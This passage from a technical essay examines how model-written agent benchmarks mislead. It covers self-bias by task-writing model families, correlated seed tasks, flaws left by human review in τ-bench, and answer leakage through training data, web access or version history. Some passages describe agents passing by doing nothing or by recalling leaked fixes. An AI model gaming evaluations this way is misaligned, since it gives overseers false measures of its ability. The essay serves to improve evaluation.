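| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.4 | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −18.5 | 41.8% | 23.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | −19.0 | 43.0% | 24.0% |

These raw gaps don't separate self-bias from task difficulty, because one family may write easier tasks than another. Some gaps are also based on few tasks. The overall scores imply that Claude's family wrote about 30 of the 750 tasks and MiniMax's about 25. GLM's family wrote about 115, so chance is unlikely to explain its whole gap, but easier tasks could.

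To tell whether an agent has an advantage on tasks its own model family wrote, or whether those tasks are just easier, an analyst has to check how other agents did on them. Suppose an agent's model family wrote ten of a benchmark's 50 tasks, and the agent passes nine of those and 26 of the other 40. The raw gap is 25 points (90% against 65%). If other agents average 80% on the ten and 60% on the 40, easier tasks account for 20 of those points, which leaves an advantage of five. A benchmark of this size could not establish an advantage that small, because for an agent that passes 70% of tasks, chance alone gives the gap between ten tasks and 40 a standard error of about 16 points.

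*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) made this adjustment on 1,800 code-completion tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about a third of the tasks, and nine newer models attempted all of them. A regression accounted for the strength of each tested model, the model family that wrote each task, and the task's programming language, type and length. The remaining effect of a tested model belonging to the same family as the task's writer was small and not statistically significant. The models' rankings on the three sets of tasks correlated at 0.91 or higher.

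*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) found much the same for agents that answer questions from a retailer's data. Three models wrote 560 questions each. After adjustment for question difficulty, the six tested models from the same families did 0.4 points worse on their own family's questions, and no family had a significant advantage.

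Without such an adjustment, a leaderboard cannot reveal self-bias. On *ComponentBench*, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had written the tasks and pages. OpenAI's models could still have had an advantage, since they might have scored even lower on tasks they hadn't written. Higher scores for the models that helped to write a benchmark don't prove self-bias either. On *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, models from the families that helped to write it scored higher overall but had no extra advantage on the model-written part, so they were probably just stronger.

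*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also found no detectable preference for a model's own writing in tests where models chose between texts. But an agent has to act on emails and documents rather than choose between them, so it might still find those written by its own model easier to follow.

The evidence of favouritism is stronger when a model also judges the agents. *GAUGE* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rate agents that had talked to simulated users, on a seven-point scale. Claude rated the Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and Claude's rating minus GPT-5.5's was 0.75 points greater for those agents than for the others. With only two judges, this difference could come from Claude favouring its own family, GPT-5.5 favouring its own, or both. The judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order (correlation 0.92).

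### Fifty tasks from ten seeds

Model-written tasks can also make a score less certain without favouring any model. If a model writes five variations on each of ten seed tasks, an agent tends to pass or fail the variations on one seed together, as it does with tasks that share a database.

Let $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$ be the variance of one result, and let $r$ be the correlation between results on two tasks from the same seed. If each seed produces $m$ tasks, the sum of their results has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2$:

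$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{sum for one seed}) = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

With $k$ independent seeds there are $n = km$ tasks. Adding up the $k$ variances and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the pass rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which measures how much the relationship between tasks inflates the variance. Dividing the number of tasks by it gives the effective number of tasks. For five tasks per seed and a correlation of 0.3,

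$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{50}{1+4\times0.3} = \frac{50}{2.2} \approx 23.$$

The standard error of the hypothetical agent's 70% score rises from 6.5 to 9.6 points. Using the effective sample size in Wilson's formula widens the interval from 56.2%–80.9% to 49.4%–84.8%.

Writing more variations of the same ten seeds barely helps. A hundred tasks from those seeds would be worth 27 independent tasks, and the total could never exceed $10/0.3$, or about 33, however many variations were written. Using more seeds helps more, since 50 tasks from 25 seeds would be worth 38. Using the seeds unevenly lowers the total. If one of the ten seeds produced 14 tasks and the other nine produced four each, the 50 tasks would be worth only 18.

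Two tasks can share few words and still depend on the same skill, so checking that they are worded differently is not enough. Kumarappan and colleagues found an average vocabulary similarity of only 0.094, on a scale from 0 to 1, between tasks written from the same prompt, but agents may still tend to pass or fail such tasks together. Builders should therefore record which seed each task came from and group the tasks by seed in the analysis.

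Models also tend to leave out the irregularities of real work. DevBench's human reviewers rejected 122 candidate tasks, most often (32% of rejections) because the code was too simple or "textbook-perfect".

### Choosing tasks by what a model can do

A benchmark can favour a model that wrote none of it if its builders used a model's results to choose the tasks. Suppose the invented agent and an equally good rival each pass 70% of a large pool of candidate tasks, but get different results on 30% of the pool. Then both pass 55% of the tasks, both fail 15%, only the agent passes another 15%, and only the rival passes the remaining 15%.

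If the builders keep only the tasks that the invented agent failed, they keep 30% of the pool, and the rival passed half of those tasks. Some of the invented agent's failures were bad luck, so it would pass some of the same tasks on a new run. Its expected score on that run is its within-task variance divided by its failure rate, $0.063/0.30$, or 21%. If the builders keep only the tasks it passed, its expected score on a new run is $0.637/0.70$, or 91%, where 0.637 is the chance that it passes a random task from the whole pool twice in a row.

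| Tasks kept | Invented agent, new run | Equally good rival |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 70% | 70% |
| Those the invented agent failed | 21% | 50% |
| Those the invented agent passed | 91% | 79% |

Using a model to choose a benchmark's tasks can work against similar models or in their favour. Chou and colleagues dropped every problem that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved in all ten attempts, which removed 25.1% of the Python problems and should work against models with similar strengths. They then had another DeepSeek model, R1, discard problems whose tests did not seem to match the description, which may favour models that read the problems as R1 does. Every task in DynamicMCPBench started as a successful run by some model, so the set excludes tasks that only people or other models could have solved.

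Guan and colleagues built a harder set of 912 new tasks around the kinds of interaction that agents had handled badly in the full benchmark. With screenshots only, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 85.4% on the full benchmark to 60.9% on the harder set, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 77.1% to 37.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the harder set, at 65.4%, and was the only model whose family had played no part in the earlier results. The results don't show whether it is the better agent, or whether it gained because other models' weaknesses shaped the set or because Claude Code built the benchmark's pages.

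SWE-Bench Pro V2 required failures from several model families when choosing tasks for its Hard split. This spreads the disadvantage across those families but does not remove it. A cleaner method is to choose tasks using models that will not appear on the leaderboard, preferably from several families.

### What reduces the bias

Experts with little time should spend it on the answer key. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics tests, a model that only reworded human-written questions had an average advantage of 0.021, while one that supplied the answers had an advantage of 0.092. For an agent benchmark, this suggests people should check the reference solutions and verifiers before they polish model-written instructions. They should also write the seeds themselves, or take them from real records, because that broadens the range of tasks. Kumarappan and colleagues based their task types on more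 than a billion code completions by real developers, but they didn't compare these tasks with ones a model invented from scratch, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

More direct evidence supports using several models as writers. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the models combine their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. In mathematics, these steps together reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the resulting tests in equal parts reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to tests whose results agreed with the pool's reduced it to 0.014. Across all the subjects and methods they tried, the full procedure cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.83.

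Most of that gain came from splitting the tasks among several models. If three models each write a third, only a third of the tasks can carry any one model's self-bias. With simple pooling, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three writers to 0.008 with seven, but increasing the number of questions from 50 to 200 did not change it. Pooling helps a model less if its family wrote none of the tasks, since all its rivals may still have a small advantage. Weighting by agreement can penalise a sound test if the other writers share the same mistake.

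Benchmark builders can also leave out each model's results on tasks written by its own family. When Kamiński and colleagues did this, GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and from second place to third, while the overall ranking hardly changed (the correlation was 0.997). But this method scores each model on a different set of tasks. If GLM's tasks were easy for every model, leaving them out lowered GLM's score but not its rivals' scores. A fairer way to compare two agents is to score both only on tasks that neither one's family wrote.

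Judges should not score any model from their own family. *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing, found that a GPT judge favoured text from other GPT models about as much as its own. Excluding that judge's scores for all GPT models did not change the ranking. *CoEval* (2026) likewise bars judges from scoring models by the same company, and found no measurable effect on its results. When there are several judges, excluding one loses little information, even if it often makes no difference to the results.

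Leaving out tasks reduces precision more on a small benchmark. If the invented agent's model family wrote ten of the 50 tasks, the agent scores 26 out of 40 on the rest, or 65%, with a Wilson interval from 49.5% to 77.9%. If a rival's family wrote another ten, only 30 tasks remain for comparing the two agents.

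## What light human review leaves uncorrected

Benchmark builders usually have people check model-written tasks before release, and the set then counts as hand-verified. The check can be anything from a five-minute read to a two-hour attempt at solving the task, and these catch different defects. People wrote and checked all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench with help from GPT-4 models, yet later auditors found faults in about half of them.

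### Reading, solving and rewriting

Suppose a customer in a draft task asks an airline's agent to add a bag and charge "the credit card", but the customer's profile lists two cards. The reference solution charges one of them. A reviewer who reads the instruction next to that solution may not notice that the instruction never says which card to use, whereas someone working only from the instruction, the policy and the database has to choose a card and so finds the gap. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes this ambiguity in τ-bench, where the verifier accepted only one of the cards.

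A reviewer who solves the task from its text alone can also catch a wrong reference solution, because the reviewer's end state won't match the reference's. Someone then has to check the policy to decide which is right.

A more thorough check is to have a second person write a new instruction and reference solution from the policy, the database and the general topic, without seeing the draft. Comparing the two versions shows what the first writer didn't think of, such as a customer who changes their mind halfway through. This takes as much work as writing a new task, so it makes most sense for a sample of the drafts.

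| Review | Defects it can reveal | Defects it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the draft beside its reference solution | Typing errors, contradictions in the text, obvious breaches of policy | Missing details that the reference solution supplies |
| Solving the task from its text alone | Missing details, impossible tasks, wrong reference solutions, verifiers that reject a valid approach | Verifiers that accept wrong work |
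| Writing the task afresh | Situations and complications that the draft leaves out | Gaps that both writers share, verifiers that accept wrong work |

Finding a lenient verifier takes deliberately wrong submissions, like those in the *Veritas* tests.

Checking tasks one by one also cannot reveal that the whole set is too uniform. Suppose a model drafts 50 airline tasks in which every customer travels alone and has a single booking. Each task is realistic, and a reviewer can correct its wording, but no single task shows that families and group bookings are missing. Builders can find such gaps by tabulating the tasks by seed, request type, number of changes required and expected outcome, then comparing the table with real customer records. Correcting individual drafts does little to reduce the correlation between tasks from the same seed, which can make 50 tasks equivalent to only 23 independent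 ones.

### What a suggested answer does to the reviewer

Reviewers who see a model's answer before forming their own may settle on one close to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. *Automation bias* is the related tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a language model's suggestions affect human labelling. Its 410 annotators, some with suggestions and some without, made more than 7,000 judgements on texts that could reasonably take more than one label. The suggestions made annotators more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Models scored higher when the assisted labels served as the answer key. A benchmark whose reviewers start from model-written reference solutions could inflate scores in the same way.

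In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. Benchmark builders who ask reviewers to fix every defect they report may therefore hear about fewer defects. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably.

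The effect can be large even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Part of the drop could be because the scans with wrong ratings were harder, but the difference between the least and most experienced radiologists suggests that knowledge gives some protection.

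Suggestions do not always bias annotators. In a study of clinical trial announcements, Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2014) had a dictionary program mark medical terms before people annotated the texts. This saved 14% to 21.5% of annotation time, with no significant change in the annotators' accuracy. It is usually easy to see whether a phrase names a symptom, so a wrong mark is easy to notice. Reviewers may miss a wrong refund in a reference solution because they have to look up the fare rules to notice it.

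None of these experiments involved agent tasks, so the size of the effect on such tasks is unknown. An easy precaution is to have reviewers write down their own answer before opening the reference solution.

### How many defects remain

Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are defective, and reviewers catch 60% of the defective ones and discard them. Out of 100 drafts, 30 are defective. The reviewers remove 18 of these and miss 12, so the 82 remaining tasks include 12 defective ones, or 14.6%. In general, if a share $d$ of drafts is defective and reviewers catch a share $c$ of those, the defective share of the kept tasks is

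$$r = \frac{d(1-c)}{1-dc}.$$

A 50-task benchmark built this way would contain about seven defective tasks. If the reviewers repaired the 18 tasks instead of discarding them, 12 of 100 would still be defective.

Reviewers also discard sound tasks by mistake, which slightly raises the share of defective tasks in the remaining set. If they discarded 20% of the 70 sound drafts, they would keep 56 alongside the same 12 defective ones, and the defective share would rise to 17.6%.

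Adding reviewers probably helps less than it would if they missed defects independently. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of defects, two would leave 6.4% of the kept tasks defective and three would leave 2.7%. SWE-bench Verified had three reviewers per task, yet at least 16.4% of its tasks turned out to be defective. Its tasks may have had more defects before review, but reviewers who read the same text beside the same reference solution probably also overlook the same defects.

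Some benchmark builders check only a sample of the finished tasks. If a careful reviewer finds no defects in 20 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the defective share is 13.9%. The same bound applies to an agent's rate of harmful acts after 20 tasks without one. For a benchmark of only 50 tasks, the bound falls to five defective tasks, or 10%, because the reviewer has inspected 40% of the set. If there were five defective tasks, a random sample of 20 would miss them all 6.7% of the time. If there were six, it would miss them all 3.7% of the time, which is below the 5% cutoff.

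Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every defect in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 60% of defects, finding none in 20 tasks from a large pool is consistent with a defective share of up to $13.9/0.6$, or about 23%.

### What two reviewers both missed

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how many defects neither found. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals they never see. Suppose reviewer A finds eight defective tasks in a set of 50, reviewer B finds six, and four tasks are on both lists. B found four of A's eight, which suggests that B catches half of all defects. Since B found six, there should be about 12 in total. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the two counts and $m$ for the overlap,

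$$\hat N = \frac{n_A n_B}{m} = \frac{8\times 6}{4} = 12.$$

The two lists together contain ten different tasks, so about two defects remain unfound.

The estimate is rough because the counts are so small. If the reviewers had agreed on three tasks instead of four, the estimated total would be 16 defects, including five that both reviewers missed.

The method assumes that the defects A finds are no easier for B to find than the others. This is usually false, because some defects are obvious and others are hidden. Suppose a set has 20 defective tasks, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each of the ten obvious ones and a 10% chance of catching each of the ten hidden ones. On average, each reviewer finds nine, and they have 6.5 in common. The formula gives a total of $81/6.5$, or about 12.5. The two lists together contain 11.5 different tasks, so this total implies that the reviewers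 missed about one, when they missed 8.5.

The estimate is also too low if one reviewer sees the other's notes, or if the same plausible reference solution misleads both. Builders should therefore treat it as a minimum when both reviewers work in the same way.

Estimating the total number of defective tasks from the overlap between two reviews can give too high a figure when the reviewers look for different things. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, a check of the wording flagged 161 tasks and a check of failed runs flagged 54, with 15 flagged by both. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives about 580 suspect tasks out of 731, far more than the roughly one third that the engineers found defective. The overlap was small mostly because the two checks were so different. Two different checks are still better for finding defects than two similar reviewers, even though they make the estimate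 unreliable.

### Correction rates in two 2026 benchmarks

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 580 service tasks whose simulated customers show emotions such as frustration or anxiety. Models wrote the tasks from sequences of tool calls that the policy allows, and a program replayed each reference solution to check that it worked. People also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, and 101 (17.4%) needed correction before they could go into the benchmark.

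This count does not show how many defects remain. If the review caught 90% of the defective tasks, there were about 112 and 11 remain. If it caught 60%, there were about 168 and 67 remain, or 11.6% of the benchmark. A second, blind review of even 50 tasks would help distinguish these cases.

Singh and colleagues added one check in which a person, using the agent's tools, completed selected tasks that every model had failed in every run. This shows that those tasks are solvable, but it cannot reveal tasks that accept wrong work, because it covers only tasks that no model had passed.

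*SkillGenBench* tests whether models can turn software projects and long documents into reusable instructions for agents. Its filter was much stricter. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* that reviewers inspected 678 model-generated candidate tasks and kept 187, or 27.6%. Each task had to be moderately difficult, clearly specified and measurable, with sound test cases covering both normal and unusual inputs. Reviewers also rejected candidates that leaked the answer.

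The 72.4% rejection rate does not measure how many tasks were defective, because a correct task could fail for being too easy. Repairable candidates also went back for revision. Despite the strict filter, the 187 tasks that passed may still contain defects the reviewers overlooked. Filtering also reduced the benchmark's precision, since its 95% intervals extend about five points either way and would have extended about 2.6 with 678 usable tasks.

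### How the τ-bench airline tasks were made

Two years earlier, Yao and colleagues had designed their database structure, tools and policies by hand. They then wrote an example record, had GPT-4 write code to generate many more, and fixed small bugs in that code themselves. The airline database contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, too many to enter by hand.

The last step was writing the tasks. A person wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on it, read the transcript and reworded whatever was unclear. They repeated this until they were certain no ambiguity remained. For the reference solution, they could copy and edit the agent's actions, which the paper describes as easier than annotating from scratch.

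This review is more thorough than a quick read, because GPT-4 Turbo attempted every task at least once. But no other model did, and an ambiguity appears in a transcript only if the model and the simulated customer happen to encounter it. If GPT-4 Turbo always chose the first credit card, the builders would never see a conversation in which the choice mattered. The person responsible for determining the correct answer also started from the agent's actions, and so saw a suggested answer before deciding.

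For the shop tasks, the builders ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each task and examined every task with a success rate at or near zero, a check that the Agentic Benchmark Checklist cites as good practice. This check finds many impossible tasks and overly strict verifiers. However, if the model breaks a rule and the reference solution makes the same mistake, the task shows a high success rate, so nobody examines it.

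### Nineteen tasks that reward doing nothing

In some airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), while an agent running GPT-4o passed about 35%.

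Each of these tasks makes sense when read alone, because a good agent has to resist a customer who insists on a forbidden refund. GPT-4o scored lower partly because it tried to help and sometimes changed something it shouldn't have. The defect is in the verifier, which cannot distinguish a justified refusal from silence. Reviewers can see how much this matters only by counting the tasks or running an empty agent on the whole set.

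If the invented agent's 50 tasks have the same mix and it passes all 19 that need no change, its other 16 passes come from the 31 tasks that do need one. Its success rate on those 31 is 52%, compared with 70% overall. Builders can fix the verifier by also requiring the agent to look up the booking and explain the refusal. At a minimum, they should publish the empty agent's score next to the others.

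### Errors in the reference solutions

Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, reviewed every task in τ-bench by hand. Of the 50 airline tasks, they list corrections to the reference actions of 24 and judge that the instructions for 31 lacked necessary detail, so at least five tasks had both faults. They estimate that the errors limited scores on the airline tasks to roughly 70%.

In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the reference solution sent the customer a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy in the same way. In another task, the verifier accepted only a booking without checked bags, although a booking with three free bags also complied with the policy. The corrected version accepts both.

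A reader could easily miss the certificate error because offering money to an unhappy passenger seems natural. Someone solving the task from only the policy and the customer's request would have had to look up the compensation rule.

A smaller share of the shop tasks had errors. The corrections cover 18 of the 115 tasks (16%, compared with 48% for the airline), and 53 instructions lacked detail (46%, compared with 62%). The 40-run check may explain some of the difference, but the airline's policy is also more complicated. In one faulty shop task, involving the order of Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, the reference solution exchanged an item for the identical item, although the shop's policy requires a different option.

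At least two of the 24 airline corrections should not affect which agents pass, because they only allow the same steps in a different order or remove unnecessary lookups, and τ-bench's verifier compares end states. Others are open to dispute. In one task, a customer says that the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original reference solution left the booking alone, but the corrected one looks it up and cancels it, so an agent that refused to take the customer's word for the approval would now fail.

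The repairs also do little to stop an agent from passing tasks by doing nothing. Going by the listed actions, four tasks that used to require a change to the database no longer do, and four others now require one, so such an agent would probably still pass about 19 tasks.

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original and repaired airline tasks, three times each. The repaired version has clearer instructions and corrected reference solutions.

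| Model | Original tasks | Repaired tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 33.6 |

GPT-5 went from last place to first, whereas the repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 hardly changed the ranking. With 50 tasks, the original gaps of two to six points between the three models meant little, so the change in order is less surprising than the unequal gains. The defects evidently lowered GPT-5's score far more than Qwen's. If GPT-5 followed the written policy more closely, it would have lost points to wrong reference solutions more often, but the published scores are not enough to confirm that.

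A verdict can be unfair even when the reference solution is perfect, because a language model plays the customer and can make mistakes. According to a wiki article on Yao and colleagues' benchmark, a later hand review of 100 airline conversations from its successor, τ²-bench, found that the simulated customer made at least one mistake in 47 of them, and a mistake serious enough to affect the outcome in 13. These errors arise during a run, so reviewing the task's text will not find them.

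### Dropping 24 tasks or repairing them

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench reports results on a subset of 26 of the 50 airline tasks. It excludes the other 24 for wrong reference solutions, conflicts with the policy, ambiguous descriptions, or past dates that make the requested action impossible. The 13 agents listed score between 21.3% and 58.8% on all 50 tasks, and between 32.1% and 83.1% on the 26. One would expect the spread to widen after removing tasks that mark correct work as wrong.

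Excluding tasks makes each score less precise. If the invented agent passes 18 of the 26 remaining tasks, or 69%, its margins compare with those from the full set as follows:

| | 50 tasks | 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 35 | 18 |
| Standard error, in points | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Wilson 95% interval | 56.2% to 80.9% | 50.0% to 83.5% |
| Smallest detectable gap between two agents, in points | 21 | 29 |

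The last row assumes that the agents disagree on 30% of the tasks. The top three scores on the reduced set are 83.1%, 80.8% and 78.5%. One task is worth 3.8 points, so first place leads third by little more than one task.

If the only alternative is to keep the defective tasks, it is still better to remove them and accept the loss of precision. The best score on the reduced set is 24 points higher than the best on the full set, while the standard error grows by less than three points. But part of that increase may come from the remaining tasks being easier. Builders have more chances to make a mistake when a request involves several bookings, payment methods and exceptions, so excluding defective tasks probably removes a disproportionate share of the complicated ones.

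The reduced set may also contain faulty tasks. Cuadron and colleagues considered 31 of the airline instructions incomplete, but only 24 tasks were dropped, so at least seven of those instructions must be among the 26 tasks that remain.

Repairing the tasks avoids the loss of precision and keeps the complicated requests. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed the original benchmark, released corrected airline and shop tasks in March 2026 as part of τ³-Bench. Sierra credits many of the changes to Amazon's audit and others to outside contributors, including Anthropic.

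The maintainers' notes, as summarised in the wiki article on Yao and colleagues' benchmark, list fixes to 27 airline and 26 shop tasks. Besides the kinds of errors already described, some tasks relied on payment methods that the customer did not have, and in others an agent could reach the correct end state by an unintended route. In the maintainers' reruns, the fixes raised airline scores by about 14 to 20 points. Changes to shop scores ranged from a slight drop to a gain of about 5.5 points. Airline scores from before and after the fixes therefore cannot be compared.

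The three counts of faulty airline tasks (24, 24 and 27) are close, but they are not independent, because Princeton's page links to the Amazon study and the maintainers worked from Amazon's corrections. The overlap between these lists therefore cannot be used to estimate how many defects remain.

None of the audits shows which errors came from model drafts. A few reference solutions contained harmless leftover calculations and flight searches that look like remnants of a copied agent transcript. The $150 certificate could also have come from a copied run, or a person could have misread the policy while writing the task. People wrote the first version of every instruction and edited every reference solution, and the published tasks do not record whether a person or a model wrote each part. Builders who want to know whether model drafts cause more errors than they prevent would have to keep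 each draft and every later edit. For comparison, they would also need people to write a random share of the tasks without a model draft.

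## How answers reach the agent, and what that does to a small benchmark

Passing a task shows little if the agent already had the answer, even when the task is clear, solvable and fairly graded. Builders usually publish their tasks and reference solutions so that others can use and check them, but anything public can end up in a model's training data or search results. The resulting bias usually raises the score and is hard to detect on a set of 50 tasks.

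### Three routes

Suppose a coding task is to fix a bug that an open-source project's developers fixed in 2022. Their fix may be in the model's training data. If the agent has web access, it may find the fix online during the test. The test environment's copy of the project may also still contain the fix in its version history, which records every change to the code.

Proving exposure in training requires knowing what data the developer used, but records of the run can reveal the other two routes. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for all three in nine setups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on existing benchmarks. They counted it as the third route when the test software itself gave the agent an answer, such as in a worked example.

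A route counted as closed only if complete evidence ruled it out, and none of the 27 checks met that standard. An open route means only that answers could have reached the agent. Only four setups had a confirmed leak, all through the test software, and one of the four used τ-bench's airline tasks. Whether a leak had occurred was also hard to judge, since the two people who coded the evidence initially agreed on only four of nine verdicts.

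Sometimes the answer is in the task's text. Jarmak cites a 2024 review in which 32.67% of one coding agent's apparent successes on the original SWE-bench involved a leaked solution. Testing only models trained before the task existed would not prevent this, because every agent has to read the instruction. Jarmak's own audit of another benchmark included an agent that only repeated each instruction, which is an easy way to find instructions that contain their answers.

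### Whether drafting the tasks opens a fourth route

A language model that helps write a benchmark does not retain what it wrote. Writing text does not change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and a new run normally starts without access to earlier conversations. The model can learn the drafts only if its developer later trains it on them.

The model may still score better on tasks it wrote, because it tends to repeat its own way of solving a task. Xu and colleagues found this self-bias in translation tests. But in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), where models wrote tasks about spotting anomalies in text, none of four model families scored highest on its own tasks, although this does not rule out a smaller advantage.

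Chou and colleagues expect DeepSeek models to have a small advantage on the coding problems that DeepSeek models wrote for them. They add that such advantages are getting harder to measure because developers train models on the outputs of other companies' models.

Drafting is therefore a separate source of bias, but it can be mistaken for a leak. Several detection methods treat a close match with the reference solution as a sign that the model memorized it. The model that wrote the solution may match it without having seen it in training.

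### How much a leak can add

Let $\ell$ be the share of tasks that leaked and $p_\ell$ the agent's success rate on those tasks without the leak. At most, the leak turns every failure on them into a pass, so

$$\text{increase in score} \le \ell\,(1-p_\ell).$$

Suppose 5 of the invented agent's 50 tasks leaked and it passed all five. It passed 30 of the other 45, or 67%. If it would have passed the leaked tasks at that same rate without the leak, the leak added $0.10 \times 0.33$, or 3.3 points, to its score. Even if it would have failed all five, the leak added only 10 points.

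A score of 30 out of 45 has a Wilson interval of 52.1% to 78.6%, and the original 70% is well inside it. If the agent's true success rate were 56.2%, the bottom of its original interval, about 16 of the 50 tasks would have to leak for leaks alone to raise its score to 70%.

A small leak can still matter, because it adds error beyond the random error that the interval accounts for. It can also change a comparison between agents. If the rival that scored 60% passed three of the five leaked tasks without help, it passed 27 of the other 45, which is still 60%. Excluding the leaked tasks then shrinks the gap between the agents from ten points to under seven.

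Strong agents gain little from leaks on ordinary tasks, since they would have passed most of them anyway. They can gain much more on defective tasks that require a detail missing from the instruction. Without the leaked answer, an agent almost always fails such a task, so $p_\ell$ is close to zero and each leaked answer adds nearly a full task to the score.

### What models recall

A *recall probe* tests whether a model can give details of a task that it could know only from training. In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to vary its approach. One judge model rated how much new, task-specific detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed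 too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the task in some cases. GPT-5.2 recalled a fix to a login function from a short piece of the description. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given only the task's number, produced details of the description and the corrected code. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't count the affected tasks, so the probe shows that the models had seen some answers but not how much this raised their scores.

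OpenAI had first noticed the problem in the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this option in about version 4.1. Tasks like this can unintentionally reveal contamination, because an agent working only from the instruction should fail them. A pass doesn't prove contamination, though, since an agent sometimes guesses the missing detail.

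In a larger study, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues gave models a task's number and a few facts from its description, then revealed more facts round by round. The models could not see the project's code. After each round, human experts checked whether the reply contained correct details that the prompt had not revealed. They found evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks for every model tested. Each model recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

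The 18% figure is more informative, because the 65% also includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project well could often guess. If 18% of the invented agent's 50 tasks had leaked this way and it had passed all nine of them, it would have passed 26 of the other 41, or 63%.

A probe can also miss contamination. A model that fails to recite a fix on request may still recognise the right approach when given the code, and no fixed number of questions can rule that out.

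### Remembering a project or remembering an answer

A model trained repeatedly on Django's code has learned where things are and what they are called, which helps with every Django task, including new ones. It may also have memorized the fix to a particular bug, which helps only with that bug. Both kinds of knowledge raise its score on SWE-bench Verified, but neither helps with a company's private code.

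Chen and colleagues measured the effect of familiarity by disguising the projects. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, and reordered and partly rewrote the code, while keeping the program's behaviour and the bug. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. In the three models for which they tested each change separately, renaming lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the description lowered them by at most two. The models also took many more steps, mostly to find their way around the code.

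To check that the disguise didn't simply make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It scored 17.3% with and without the disguise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test could have missed a drop as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified. There, the same model lost about a quarter of its passes under the disguise, which would be only about four points on the new tasks. If the disguise changed the result on a tenth of the 110 tasks, the 95% margin on the difference between one run of each version would be about six points either way. The number of steps is more convincing evidence, since the disguise raised it by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

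These results do not show whether the models remembered the projects or the answers, because the disguise hides both. Yang and colleagues came closer to separating the two by comparing each benchmark task with another fixed bug from the same project and period. Knowledge of the project should help equally with both, so a better result on the benchmark task would suggest that the models remembered that task.

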